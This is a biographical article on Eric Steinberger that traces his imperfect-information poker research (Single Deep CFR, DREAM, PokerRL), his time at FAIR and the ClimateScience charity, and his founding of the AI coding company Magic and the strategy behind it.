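# Eric Steinberger's career, from poker AI research at Meta to chief executive of Magic

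## Who Eric Steinberger is and how he learned AI in Vienna, up to 2018

Eric Steinberger is a Vienna-born AI researcher and the chief executive of Magic, which he and Sebastian De Ro founded in 2022 to build AI that writes software. Before founding Magic, he published algorithms for playing poker and co-founded an educational charity, ClimateScience. He also worked part time at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the AI lab of the company now called Meta, while studying computer science at Cambridge. Magic's website is magic.dev, and the company is not connected with Magic Leap, the headset maker. Steinberger is also not Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer who created the AI agent OpenClaw.

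His papers are about AI programs that learn to play games with hidden information. The basic ideas of this field come up again in nearly everything he did afterwards.

### Games with hidden information

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher, without being given the correct answers. The result is a policy, a rule that gives every available action a probability in every situation. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the same system, so the opposition gets harder as the system improves, and training doesn't require records of expert games.

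In chess or Go, both players see the whole board, but poker players hold private cards. This makes poker an imperfect-information game, in which players cannot see everything that matters. A good poker player has to vary their play unpredictably and in the right proportions.

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose one player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices should throw paper every round, which is the strongest possible reply, or best response. Paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, so at one chip a round the opponent gains a quarter of a chip on average. That average gain is the exploitability of the first player's strategy. A player who mixes all three throws equally has an exploitability of zero, because no reply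 gains anything on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium.

The same measure appears in Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, the paper that eventually came out of his school-age project. For a pair of strategies σ,

$$e(\sigma) = -\sum_{i} u_i(\sigma_i, BR(\sigma_i))$$

where $u_i$ is player i's expected winnings and $BR(\sigma_i)$ is the best response to that player's strategy. The formula adds up what each player would lose to a perfect opponent. If both players use the lopsided mix above, it gives half a chip.

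Poker also involves bluffing. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round and a player bets 100 more, sometimes with a hand sure to win and sometimes with one sure to lose. The opponent must put in 100 chips for a chance to win 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold; if more often, the opponent should always call. The value of a middling hand therefore depends on how often the other player bluffs, which should itself depend on how often people call. Because of this circularity, a program cannot judge a poker position in isolation, the way a chess program can judge a board. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which Steinberger learned from when he was starting out, describes this as recursive reasoning.

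### School in Vienna

The fullest account of his teens is a September 2024 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Some caution is warranted because Sequoia, a venture capital firm, has money in Magic, the host calls Steinberger a wunderkind, and nearly all of the story is his own recollection, at least six years after the events. He does correct one flattering claim, that he outdid a leading poker researcher while in high school, by saying he thinks he had just graduated.

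Steinberger says that at around 14 he spent about a year looking through physics, mathematics, biology and medicine for something worth doing with his life. He settled on AI because he thought a good enough system could do all the other work, so he didn't have to choose. Mathematics came more naturally to him, but he doubted that it stayed useful beyond a certain point. He barely knew how to program at the time and learned because AI required it. He says he was bad at it for a long time.

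He got much of his early teaching online. He began studying physics and computer science at 14 through OpenCourseWare, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's free online lecture material, according to *Meet the team!*, ClimateScience's page of staff biographies. *Eric Steinberger*, a profile on the website of the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, a business network, gives the same account in almost the same words. Both accounts probably come from Steinberger himself, so the second adds little support to the first.

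Steinberger attended HTL Spengergasse, a technical secondary school in Vienna. Its headmaster, Gerhard Hager, and the teacher Harald Zumpf trace its history in the school's promotional article *Die Ausbildung der Zukunft* ("The education of the future", 2021). Empress Maria Theresa founded it in 1758 as a drawing academy, when the textile trade was short of skilled workers, and most of the curriculum has since shifted to computing. In September 2017 the computing department started a programme for gifted pupils under Zumpf, who each year picks students with excellent marks and a special talent, often in AI. On top of normal lessons, they work on projects for partner companies in the school's innovation lab, and outside specialists help where the teachers lack the expertise. Hager and Zumpf mention graduates at Cambridge and MIT but don't name them, so it is unclear whether Steinberger is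 among them.

De Ro contributed to the poker project that Steinberger began at school. In the acknowledgments of his 2019 paper, Steinberger thanked De Ro for work on auxiliary tools in the code, and the school for giving the project access to its infrastructure at an early stage. Steinberger and De Ro founded Magic three years later.

The evidence for his student research is thinner. ClimateScience, the charity he ran as chief executive, lists work at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, and at the University of Luxembourg before he finished his first year at Cambridge, but its page gives no supervisors, projects or dates. It is reasonable to believe that he spent some time at both places, though how much he did there is unclear. When he explained to Sequoia Capital how he learned to do research, he mentioned neither university and credited one paper and one person.

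### Months with DeepStack

The paper, by Moravčík and colleagues, described DeepStack, a program that plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Steinberger calls it the first paper he ever tried to understand deeply. He spent months on it, followed its references from one paper to the next, and rebuilt the program himself.

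The game was a demanding place to start because it has more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs grouped similar hands and bets until about 10^14 situations remained, then solved that smaller game before play began. They used methods such as counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that repeatedly plays against itself and moves towards the actions that would have won more. This grouping discarded too much information. Moravčík and colleagues report that opponents built to find weaknesses could beat four such programs by more than three big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), whereas folding every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

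DeepStack solves the next part of the game afresh each time it has to act, rather than preparing a complete strategy beforehand. It carries forward only the probability of its holding each possible pair of cards, given how it has played the hand so far, and an estimate of what the opponent could expect to win with each possible pair. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of everything beyond. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations that they had already solved, none of them taken from human games. The trained program could decide in under five seconds on a single gaming graphics card.

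Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack in November and December 2016. DeepStack won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand; professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant amount. Moravčík and colleagues also proved that if the network's error stays below ε and the solver runs for T rounds, exploitability stays below $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't apply to the version that played the professionals, because it considered only a few bet sizes to keep up a human pace.

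The DeepStack paper first appeared in January 2017 and was published in *Science* that March. In 2024 Steinberger said he had seen the importance of AI ten years earlier, which dates the decision he made at 14 to about 2014. If DeepStack was his first real contact with research, that contact came about three years later, near the end of school. At 14 he had only an ambition and a set of online lectures. He remembers presenting a to-do list for building AGI at a conference around 2017, while he was still at school. He now says the list was wrong, and that he was sure of it even then.

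### A year of criticism from Johannes Heinrich

Having understood one algorithm, Steinberger set out to beat another, neural fictitious self-play. Heinrich and Silver (2016) had introduced it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. Johannes Heinrich had written his doctorate under David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Heinrich had since joined DeepMind too.

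Their method fixes a problem with plain self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps switching to the best response to its opponent's latest habit cycles through rock, paper and scissors and never settles. In an older method called fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour over the whole history of play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' averages then approach a Nash equilibrium, even while their individual moves keep cycling. Heinrich and Silver did this with two neural networks per player. One uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to what the others have done so far. The other learns to imitate the player's own past best responses, so it becomes a running average of them, and this average is the player's final strategy. During training, each player mostly follows its average but switches to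 its best response in a small share of games (a tenth, in their tests on a toy version of poker), because otherwise the second network would have nothing new to imitate.

On that toy game, Leduc hold'em, which has a six-card deck, exploitability fell to 0.06, while standard reinforcement learning methods failed to converge. In limit hold'em, a full-sized game with fixed bets, the method came close to the best programs of the day without any built-in poker knowledge. Steinberger later released his own implementation, *Neural Fictitious Self-Play*, as open code. It reached the same 0.06 on Leduc after 19 hours on one rented machine. The code shows that he eventually understood Heinrich's algorithm in detail, but it dates from 2019 or later, so it is not evidence of what he understood as a schoolboy.

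Steinberger sent Heinrich an email that he later recalled as five pages long. He wrote that he meant to beat the algorithm from Heinrich's doctorate and listed ten ideas for doing so, but admitted that he did not know which would work. He asked for a session of criticism every two weeks for a year, as a sort of compressed doctorate, and asked Heinrich not to go easy on him for being in high school. Heinrich agreed, and Steinberger remembers the sessions as brutal.

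At one point Steinberger and Heinrich had a version that worked, but not very well. They discussed whether to publish it, though neither liked it. Steinberger remembers that Heinrich was close to giving up on him and said the idea might not work. Steinberger insisted that they continue, then went for a walk and wondered whether he was capable of it. They had a good version a month or two later. He told Sequoia Capital that he has not felt that much doubt since.

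The acknowledgments of the 2019 paper confirm the mentoring, as they open with thanks to Heinrich for his mentorship and for discussions throughout the project. The ten ideas, the fortnightly schedule and the near-abandonment rest on Steinberger's memory alone. There is also no direct evidence beyond his own account that he reached his original goal, because the paper's experiments test his algorithm against a newer one, Deep CFR, and include no match against Heinrich's. The timing is consistent, since a year of sessions that started after months on DeepStack would run from some point in 2017 into 2018, and Steinberger says he had just left school when the project was done.

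His advice to young researchers comes mostly from this episode. He tells them to write long emails to the best people in the field, with specific ideas about those people's work. He says that five pages got him help every time, and that the two-paragraph messages he now receives show him why others think cold emails fail. He also recommends reading every paper they come across, because reading gets faster with practice and old ideas turn out to be the missing parts of new ones. He advises against taking a doctorate merely to qualify for a job. All of this worked for him, but he concedes that he can only speak for people with his goals and temperament.

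## Poker research at Cambridge and Meta, 2018 to 2021

While Steinberger was finishing the project he had begun at school, Noam Brown, a much better-known researcher, was working on the same problem. Brown was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked at FAIR. In November 2018 he and three co-authors released the first version of *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an algorithm called Deep CFR. In January 2019 Steinberger released a paper introducing Single Deep CFR (SD-CFR), a simpler and more accurate version of Brown's algorithm. The change is small, but understanding it requires knowing how CFR, the older method behind both, arrives at a strategy.

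### Regret and the average strategy

CFR begins with two players who act at random and improves both over many iterations of self-play. It keeps a table with a row for every decision a player could face. Each row is identified by what the player can see at that moment: their own cards, any shared cards and the betting so far.

On each iteration, the program calculates how much more the player would have won, on average, by always taking a given action at that decision and otherwise playing as before. This difference is the action's regret, which is negative if the action would have done worse. The program multiplies the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player were trying to reach it. The "counterfactual" in the name refers to this assumption about the player.

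The program adds up each action's regrets across iterations and sets the next strategy by regret matching, which ignores negative totals and plays the remaining actions in proportion to theirs. Suppose that raising has a total regret of 3, calling 1 and folding −2. The positive totals sum to 4, so the player now raises with probability 0.75, calls with probability 0.25 and never folds. In general,

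$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a) = \frac{\max(R^t(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^t(I,b),\,0)}$$

where $R^t(I,a)$ is the total regret of action $a$ at decision $I$ after $t$ iterations, and the sum runs over all the actions $b$ available there. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses among them at random.

In most versions of CFR these strategies never settle, much as a learner playing rock, paper, scissors keeps switching moves to beat its opponent. But their average approaches a Nash equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, no fixed strategy would have won that player more than ε extra per game against the strategies the opponent used. Playing against all of those strategies is equivalent to playing against their average. Since one player's winnings are the other's losses, the two average strategies have a combined exploitability of at most 2ε. Regret matching drives ε towards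 zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations. This bound doesn't apply to the latest strategy, which may still be easy to beat.

The averaging takes some care. A strategy that rarely reaches a decision should count for little there. Brown and Steinberger also both use a variant called linear CFR, which gives iteration $t$ a weight of $t$ because the early strategies are poor. In some large games this change alone makes CFR up to a hundred times faster. The average is then

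$$\bar\sigma(I,a) = \frac{\sum_t t\,\pi^t(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t t\,\pi^t(I)}$$

where $\pi^t(I)$ is the probability that the player's own choices on iteration $t$ lead to decision $I$.

### Deep CFR's two approximations

A table with a row for every decision is impractical in a large game. Flop hold'em, a shortened form of poker that Brown and colleagues used for testing, has two betting rounds and three shared cards but still more than a billion decisions. Deep CFR replaces the table with a neural network of about 99,000 parameters, which can estimate regrets in situations that never came up in training.

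On each iteration, the program plays a sample of hands. Whenever the player in training has to act, the program tries every action and follows each one to the end of the hand. It samples only one possibility each time the opponent acts or cards are dealt. It saves the resulting regrets in a memory and trains a new value network to predict them. It then applies regret matching to the predictions to get the next strategy.

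The value networks supply the individual strategies but not their average, so Deep CFR keeps samples of the strategies it used during training in a second memory. At the end, it trains one more network to imitate their average and uses only that network to play. Errors can enter both when the value networks approximate the regrets and when the final network approximates the average. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that Deep CFR outperformed neural fictitious self-play, the algorithm from Heinrich's doctorate that Steinberger had set out to beat.

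### Single Deep CFR

Steinberger saw that the final network was unnecessary. Each value network already contains one iteration's strategy in compressed form, so a program that keeps all of them can reproduce the average. SD-CFR picks one stored network at the start of each hand, with probability proportional to its iteration number, and plays the whole hand with it.

Suppose that training lasted two iterations. Network 1 reaches a certain decision half the time and always raises there. Network 2 always reaches it and never raises. The averaging formula gives a probability of raising of

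$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 \times 0}{1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1} = \frac{0.5}{2.5} = 0.2$$

In 30 hands played by SD-CFR's method, with weights of 1 and 2, the player uses network 1 in about 10 hands, reaches the decision in 5 of them and raises each time. The player uses network 2 in the other 20, reaches the decision in all of them and never raises. The player therefore raises in 5 of the 25 hands that reach the decision, which is again 0.2. This only works if the player keeps the same network throughout the hand. A player who drew a new network at the decision would raise a third of the time, because the draw would not account for network 1 reaching the decision in only half its hands.

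Steinberger proved that if the value networks are perfect, SD-CFR plays exactly the average strategy of linear CFR. Deep CFR has no such guarantee even then, because its limited memory may miss some decisions. He acknowledged that a better approximation doesn't necessarily produce stronger play, so he also compared the two algorithms in practice.

Deep CFR and SD-CFR train their value networks in the same way, so Steinberger could give both algorithms the same networks. Any difference in the results therefore came from how each algorithm averaged its strategies. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, SD-CFR reached a lower exploitability over five runs, although he had chosen settings that favoured Deep CFR. In a larger test, he had the two algorithms play 3 million hands at each evaluation in 5-Flop Hold'em, a version of flop hold'em with five shared cards instead of three. SD-CFR won clearly,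 both before and after Deep CFR's strategy memory filled up at about iteration 120. The margin of error was around 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and 10 thousandths is a good winning margin between human players in a similar game.

SD-CFR also needed far less storage than Deep CFR. Its networks took up 120 megabytes of disk space in total, while each of Deep CFR's strategy memories needed about 25 gigabytes during training.

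To find out where Deep CFR's final network went wrong, Steinberger measured how far its action probabilities were from SD-CFR's. The total difference across actions was 0.012 at the first decision of a hand but rose to 0.175 at the sixth, meaning the network had by then shifted nearly nine percentage points of probability from some actions to others. Late decisions come up less often, so the network probably had fewer examples of them to learn from.

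He reported two limits. The gap between the algorithms was smaller in a larger variant of Leduc, with 12 card ranks instead of three and up to six bets per round. He suspected that small errors mattered less there because a slightly wrong probability reveals less about a player's card when there are 12 possibilities. The other limit was storage. When he kept only a random sample of up to 1,000 old networks, exploitability stopped improving and began to oscillate. He didn't expect storage to be much of a problem in practice, since even 25,000 networks would fit in 10 gigabytes.

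### Joining Brown at FAIR

Steinberger developed SD-CFR, an improvement on an algorithm from FAIR, before he had any job there. By his own account, he had just left school when he finished the work, and he was at university when Brown contacted him. The version of the paper for a December 2019 workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, gives his affiliation as undergraduate in computer science at Cambridge, with no mention of Meta. The popular version of the story makes him younger than he was. The host of Sequoia Capital's podcast has him outdoing Brown, and then working with him, while still at school.

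Steinberger is also more modest about the achievement than his host. He says that his algorithm beat Brown's "by a little bit", that Brown needed about three months for a paper that took Steinberger a couple of years, and that Brown would have found the improvement the next day. He may be too modest, but the two algorithms are very similar. He and Brown had separately reached many of the same ideas, so most of his work was already in Brown's paper when Steinberger's appeared. The published version of Deep CFR credits Steinberger with the alternative of storing the value networks and notes that it removes the final network's error.

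Brown got in touch because of the paper. Steinberger then worked part time as a researcher at FAIR during his degree, and he thinks he started in his first term. He worked with Brown for two years and remembers calls in which they settled problems that might otherwise have become six-month projects. These details are Steinberger's recollections, but the paper he and Brown published together in 2020 confirms his position at FAIR.

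Brown was already famous in the field for Libratus and Pluribus, programs that defeated top professionals at no-limit poker. Brown says on his website that he created both with his adviser at Carnegie Mellon, and neither was Steinberger's work.

### DREAM

Deep CFR and SD-CFR need a perfect simulator of the game, because they try every action at a decision by returning to the same moment in the same hand and continuing differently. Most situations outside games can't be replayed this way. A negotiator who makes an offer, for example, never finds out what would have followed from a different one. In *DREAM*, Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) adapted CFR into a model-free algorithm, which learns only from games as they unfold, taking one action at each decision. Steinberger listed two affiliations on the paper, FAIR and his charity ClimateScience.

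The difficulty is that the program's estimates are noisy. Suppose an action is worth 5 chips and the program tries it a tenth of the time. To get the right average, the program must multiply each result by ten (a correction known as importance sampling), so its estimate is 50 chips when it tries the action and zero when it doesn't. The average is correct, but the individual estimates are so far off that a network trained on them learns slowly or not at all. SD-CFR performed poorly when Steinberger and colleagues switched it to single actions without other changes.

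DREAM reduces the noise with a baseline, a guess at what each action is worth. If $b$ is the baseline, $v$ the result and $\xi$ the probability of trying the action, the estimate is

$$\hat v = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{v - b}{\xi} & \text{if the program tried the action} \\ b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a baseline of 4 in the example above, the estimate is 14 chips a tenth of the time and 4 chips otherwise. The average is still 5, but the variance, a measure of spread, falls from 225 to 9. A bad baseline also keeps the average correct but reduces the variance less.

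Researchers had already used baselines in versions of CFR that rely on tables. DREAM's new step was to have a neural network learn them. This network takes both players' cards as input, which is possible because the program plays both sides during training, and it is not used in the finished strategy. To play, DREAM uses SD-CFR's method of drawing one stored network for each hand.

Steinberger and colleagues tested DREAM on Leduc and flop hold'em, running each experiment three times. In Leduc, it needed about a hundredth as many samples as Heinrich's neural fictitious self-play, and it matched SD-CFR without needing a simulator. In flop hold'em, it was far less exploitable than neural fictitious self-play after several days of training. Steinberger's 2019 paper had not included a direct comparison with that algorithm. The flop hold'em result is less certain because the game is too large to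 calculate exploitability exactly. Steinberger and colleagues instead trained another program to beat DREAM and measured how much it won, but a perfect opponent might have won more.

Their convergence proof also contains a reason for caution about longer games. The bound on a player's average regret includes the term

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left(\frac{|A|}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the share of moves that the program makes at random to explore, and $d$ is the largest number of decisions that a player can face in one game. With three actions and half the moves random, the part in brackets comes to 216 for a game of three decisions and more than 60 million for a game of ten. Enough iterations will eventually outweigh any such number, but "enough" may be far more than anyone can run. Leduc and flop hold'em have only two betting rounds each, so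 the experiments did not put this to much of a test.

### Later tests of DREAM

Two years later, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022) showed in *ESCHER* that the problem was real by measuring the variance of the regret estimates from which DREAM's network learns. In Leduc, the variance was 280 for DREAM and 5.3 for their own algorithm, ESCHER. In Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces, it was about 530 million for DREAM and 0.13 for ESCHER on a five-by-five board.

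ESCHER avoids the large multipliers by using the learned value of each action directly as its estimate, rather than as a baseline to correct, and by exploring with a rule that stays the same from one iteration to the next. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won more than 90 per cent of its games against DREAM, which did no better there than random play.

High variance did not always make DREAM perform poorly. In a tic-tac-toe game with hidden moves, its variance was about 46 million, yet ESCHER was only competitive with it. McAleer and colleagues also credit DREAM's baselines with reducing variance. In Leduc, the same kind of sampling without baselines had a variance of 2,200. Their main criticism is that the baselines stop working as games get longer or offer more actions, as the bound in the DREAM paper had suggested they might.

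DREAM's baselines have remained useful even though newer algorithms have outperformed DREAM itself. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (November 2025), Xu, Li and colleagues chose DREAM's approach to noise over ESCHER's because ESCHER needs very accurate values and therefore a lot of training time. They combined the baselines with newer forms of CFR that discount old regrets and discard negative ones. The two resulting algorithms approached equilibrium faster than DREAM in most of eight test games. In flop hold'em against five simple rule-based opponents, they won about 11 chips a hand on average, while DREAM lost 2, a result too uncertain to distinguish from breaking even. The comparisons did not include ESCHER.

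More fundamentally, CFR may not be necessary for this kind of learning. Researchers had long assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that score well, fail in games with hidden information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had tuned these methods badly. They wrote code to calculate exact exploitability in five fairly large games and did 7,000 training runs. None of the specialised algorithms they tried, including ESCHER and neural fictitious self-play, outperformed the ordinary methods. They did not test DREAM, but they name its noisy feedback as a weakness.

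Xu and colleagues found that two policy gradient methods performed poorly, but Rudolph and colleagues tested three others. Deep CFR methods have clearly improved since DREAM, but it is doubtful that they have any advantage over a well-tuned simple method. The study by Rudolph and colleagues is the better evidence on that point because it used larger games and exact measurements.

Steinberger also released PokerRL, a set of tools for poker research, in 2019 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. It provides poker games, training code that runs on a laptop or a cluster, and four ways to measure how good a program is. These range from exact exploitability in small games to an approximate method, also used for DREAM, that trains an opponent to exploit the program. On the *PokerRL* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software, he thanks De Ro for a tool that draws game trees and for help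 with the code that ranks poker hands.

Researchers still compare their work with PokerRL. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes it as one of the most efficient open-source programs of its type for poker, although Steinberger had labelled its versions of CFR "unoptimized". On a problem from the last betting round of a hand, the paper's new solver reached about one-seventh of PokerRL's exploitability in the same time.

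## From a climate charity to founding Magic, 2019 to 2023

Steinberger started the climate charity ClimateScience while still doing his poker research. In August 2019 he and Isabel Key, a Cambridge student specialising in zoology, began posting educational cartoons on Instagram. They had searched online for ways to solve climate change and found mostly anxiety and advertisements for eco-friendly products, according to ClimateScience's *Understanding climate change shouldn't be so complicated*. They turned scientific articles into short illustrated explanations and had 40,000 followers within about two months. People wrote in offering to help, and the account grew into the charity.

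### ClimateScience and leaving Cambridge

ClimateScience makes free teaching material about solutions to climate change. By 2021 it had published online courses, worksheets for teachers, a children's book and a quiz app with more than 700 questions. It also ran an Olympiad for people aged 14 to 25, with a $10,000 prize pool. The finalists met during the UN climate summit. Science writers drafted the courses, several reviewers checked each one, and outside specialists commented. The advisers named in ClimateScience's *Who are we?* include Renate Christ, a former head of the secretariat of the UN's climate science panel.

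Volunteers did most of the work. The charity had ten of them in December 2019, 100 in 2020, and 260 contributors and 400 community leaders by about 2021. Steinberger speaks of 1,000 volunteers, and his biography for WISE, an education summit in Qatar, lists 1,200 from 40 countries, so a peak of 1,000 is plausible. Estimates of the audience vary more, from just over 100,000 learners in the charity's entry for the New European Bauhaus Prizes, an EU award, to over a million in the WISE biography. The larger number may include people who only saw a post or a video.

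Key left in early 2020, and Steinberger ran the charity as chief executive. He told Sequoia Capital that it worked like a startup, with clear objectives and very long hours, but with "no money in, no money out". That is an exaggeration, though the sums were small for an organisation with hundreds of contributors. Open Charities' *CLIMATE SCIENCE LTD*, a copy of the official register entry, shows income of £129,205 in 2020 and spending of £128,873 in 2021. Some of the money came from the foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

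For three months Steinberger studied at Cambridge, worked for FAIR and ran the charity at the same time. He remembers this as terrible, and concluded that he could do two things well but not three. He gave up the degree. According to WISE, he had completed one year. He probably left in late 2019 or 2020, because his December 2019 workshop paper lists him as a Cambridge undergraduate, while DREAM, from the following year, lists only FAIR and ClimateScience as his affiliations. The WISE biography places his job at Facebook AI before the charity, but the DREAM paper shows that the two overlapped.

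### The missing item on the AGI to-do list

Steinberger says he would never have started anything else if he had known how close AGI was. He had thought it was about 20 years away, but changed his mind because of progress on one item of the AGI to-do list he had first presented around 2017.

He likes to start a project with a definite question, because he can't plan the work without one. He had one for most items on the list, but he had no idea how to make a model reason about things in general. His poker programs learned to play well because the rules of poker fix which actions are possible and who wins, but nothing they learned would help them write an essay. Language models, by contrast, could attempt almost any task involving text but were unreliable at hard ones.

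Early results from language models, especially those trained on code, suggested a way to get both. Steinberger proposed to take a language model, which already had the breadth, and improve it with the reinforcement learning that had worked well in games. Code is convenient for this because a computer can run and test a program, which gives a score much as the end of a poker hand does.

He gave a similar explanation at the time, telling TechCrunch in February 2023 that he had realised he could combine language models trained on code with his research on reinforcement learning and "neural memory". His poker papers cover the reinforcement learning but not the memory research.

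Steinberger calls the proposal very simple and says many details were still missing, including how to make the method efficient. He told Sequoia's host, Sonya Huang, that his list might still be wrong and would stay hypothetical until AGI existed. Huang replied that the field was following it quite closely. Steinberger didn't go through the 2017 version item by item, so it is hard to judge how much he had foreseen.

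### Founding Magic with Sebastian De Ro

Steinberger ran ClimateScience until January 2022 and started Magic that March, according to Stackforce, a talent database. His co-founder, Sebastian De Ro, had more experience with commercial software. De Ro had been a lead developer at twinformatics and a senior software engineer at ÖBB, Austria's national railway. He then spent more than three years at the software company FireStart, first as development lead and finally as chief technology officer, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. The two had worked together before, as Steinberger thanked De Ro in his 2019 paper for help with the code. At Magic, Steinberger became chief executive and De Ro chief technology officer.

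Magic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to build and safely deploy "aligned, superhuman AGI", where "aligned" means the system does what people intend. The legal form allows the directors to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't guarantee that they will.

In February 2023 Magic announced that it had raised $23 million, which brought its total to $28 million. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round, according to Magic's press release in Venture Capital Access Online, *Magic.dev Raises $28 Million To Build AI Software Engineer* (2023). The investor Elad Gil, the venture firm Amplify Partners and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, also took part. Friedman had helped create GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer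 types. CapitalG wrote in *Magic* (2023) that it was backing something more ambitious, an "AI colleague" that would keep learning about the work and the person it was working with.

SiliconANGLE's *Magic raises $23M to build an AI-driven tool* (2023) reported that the company had six employees, planned to grow to 25, and offered a waiting list in place of a product. Magic also claimed, without giving measurements, that its own neural network design could read 100 times more lines of code than a transformer, the standard design for language models. This would matter a great deal for programming, because a change in one file can break something in another. A standard transformer compares each piece of text with all the others, so reading 100 times as much takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

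Steinberger demonstrated the software in May 2023 in the This Week in Startups episode *Magic.dev CEO Eric Steinberger on making developers bionic*. The demonstration took about five minutes of the 57-minute episode, and he then discussed why Magic was building its own language model and how much time the tool could save. A short demonstration by a tool's maker can show that it works on a chosen example, but not how often it works. In a 2023 remark quoted in Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”*, Steinberger said he expected early releases to need human supervision.

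Steinberger says running ClimateScience taught him nothing he could use at Magic, because managing 1,000 volunteers with hardly any money is very different from managing 20 engineers with a lot of it.

### Software engineering first

Steinberger made his fullest case for the company in 2024, on Sequoia's podcast and in the No Priors episode *Building toward a bright post-AGI future with Eric Steinberger from Magic.dev*. Sequoia and Elad Gil, one of the two hosts of No Priors, were both investors in Magic, so neither setting was hostile.

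Steinberger first argues that software engineering is the smallest ability that leads to all the others. AI models are software, so an AI that is good enough at engineering could do the job of everyone at Magic, including building better models. Those models could then do the rest of the world's work. He calls this the "minimum viable AGI", and it is why Magic doesn't make a video generator. He admires OpenAI's Sora but thinks it is irrelevant to AGI if models will soon be able to program themselves.

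The step from engineering to research is the weak one. Steinberger's own account of what makes researchers great has little to do with writing code. He praises Brown for picking the right problems before others can see that they are right, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, for simply knowing what will work. He also says the best ideas need some "leaps" beyond recombining what is known, and that he finds these hard himself. A model could be an excellent programmer and still lack these abilities, in which case it would speed up Magic's researchers without replacing them.

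Even the engineering requires very high reliability. Steinberger wants an AI that he can leave alone over lunch, and he thinks a 96 per cent success rate would be too low, because he would still have to check the code. Errors also accumulate over a long project. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Steinberger accepts that the last few percentage points are the hardest to gain, as they have been for self-driving cars.

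He is less careful in discussing what happens to the programmers. Most people used to be farmers, he says, and an economy that produces more with less effort only has to work out how to distribute the results. But he doesn't propose a way to distribute them, which is what worries most people about automation.

### Owning the model

In 2023 and 2024 a startup could build a coding tool by paying a company such as OpenAI for access to its model. Steinberger thinks this is a trap because, if the tool succeeds, the supplier can double the price of its next model, launch a competing product and undercut the startup. He therefore expects the profits from AI to go to the companies that make the models and the hardware, and "never" to those that make applications.

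Huang objected that many companies worth $10 billion or more run on rented cloud computing. Steinberger answered that Netflix, Airbnb and Uber are much harder to build than a chat window. He said that a couple of people maintained Magic's own application, and that a new startup could build something similar with its first small investment. He conceded that renting a model may be fine in markets where revenue is spread over many companies.

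His argument is strongest if there is only one good supplier. If several companies sell models of similar quality, an application's maker can switch whenever one of them raises its price. The coding tool Cursor is a good test of the argument because it became popular while relying on other companies' models. According to a congressional report described by The Record (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, Cursor's maker has also adopted Chinese models that anyone can download. Once a company has such a model on its own computers, no supplier can raise the model's price.

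But SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI, bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, as DevOps.com (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. SpaceX thought Cursor was worth buying, so Steinberger was wrong that applications never capture any value. He has a better case that application companies come under pressure to join a model developer, though a single acquisition can't establish that.

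### Enough money, not the most

Training its own models put Magic in competition with companies that had far more to spend. Steinberger argues that the important question is how much AGI costs, not how much a company can raise. If Magic can afford it, he says, a rival with 100 times the hardware won't get there much sooner. He also argues that once a few companies have AGI, each can show investors a return and raise more. He puts the cost well below $100 billion, but calls this a bet and admits that Magic will not have the money if he is wrong.

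The bet is riskier than he makes it sound, partly because of his own first argument. If AI systems take over AI research, the amount of research a company can do depends on how many copies of them it can run, and therefore on its hardware. A richer rival that reached AGI at the same time could improve its models faster from then on. Money also helps before that point, because researchers have to find the right ideas by experiment, and a company with more computing power can run more experiments at once.

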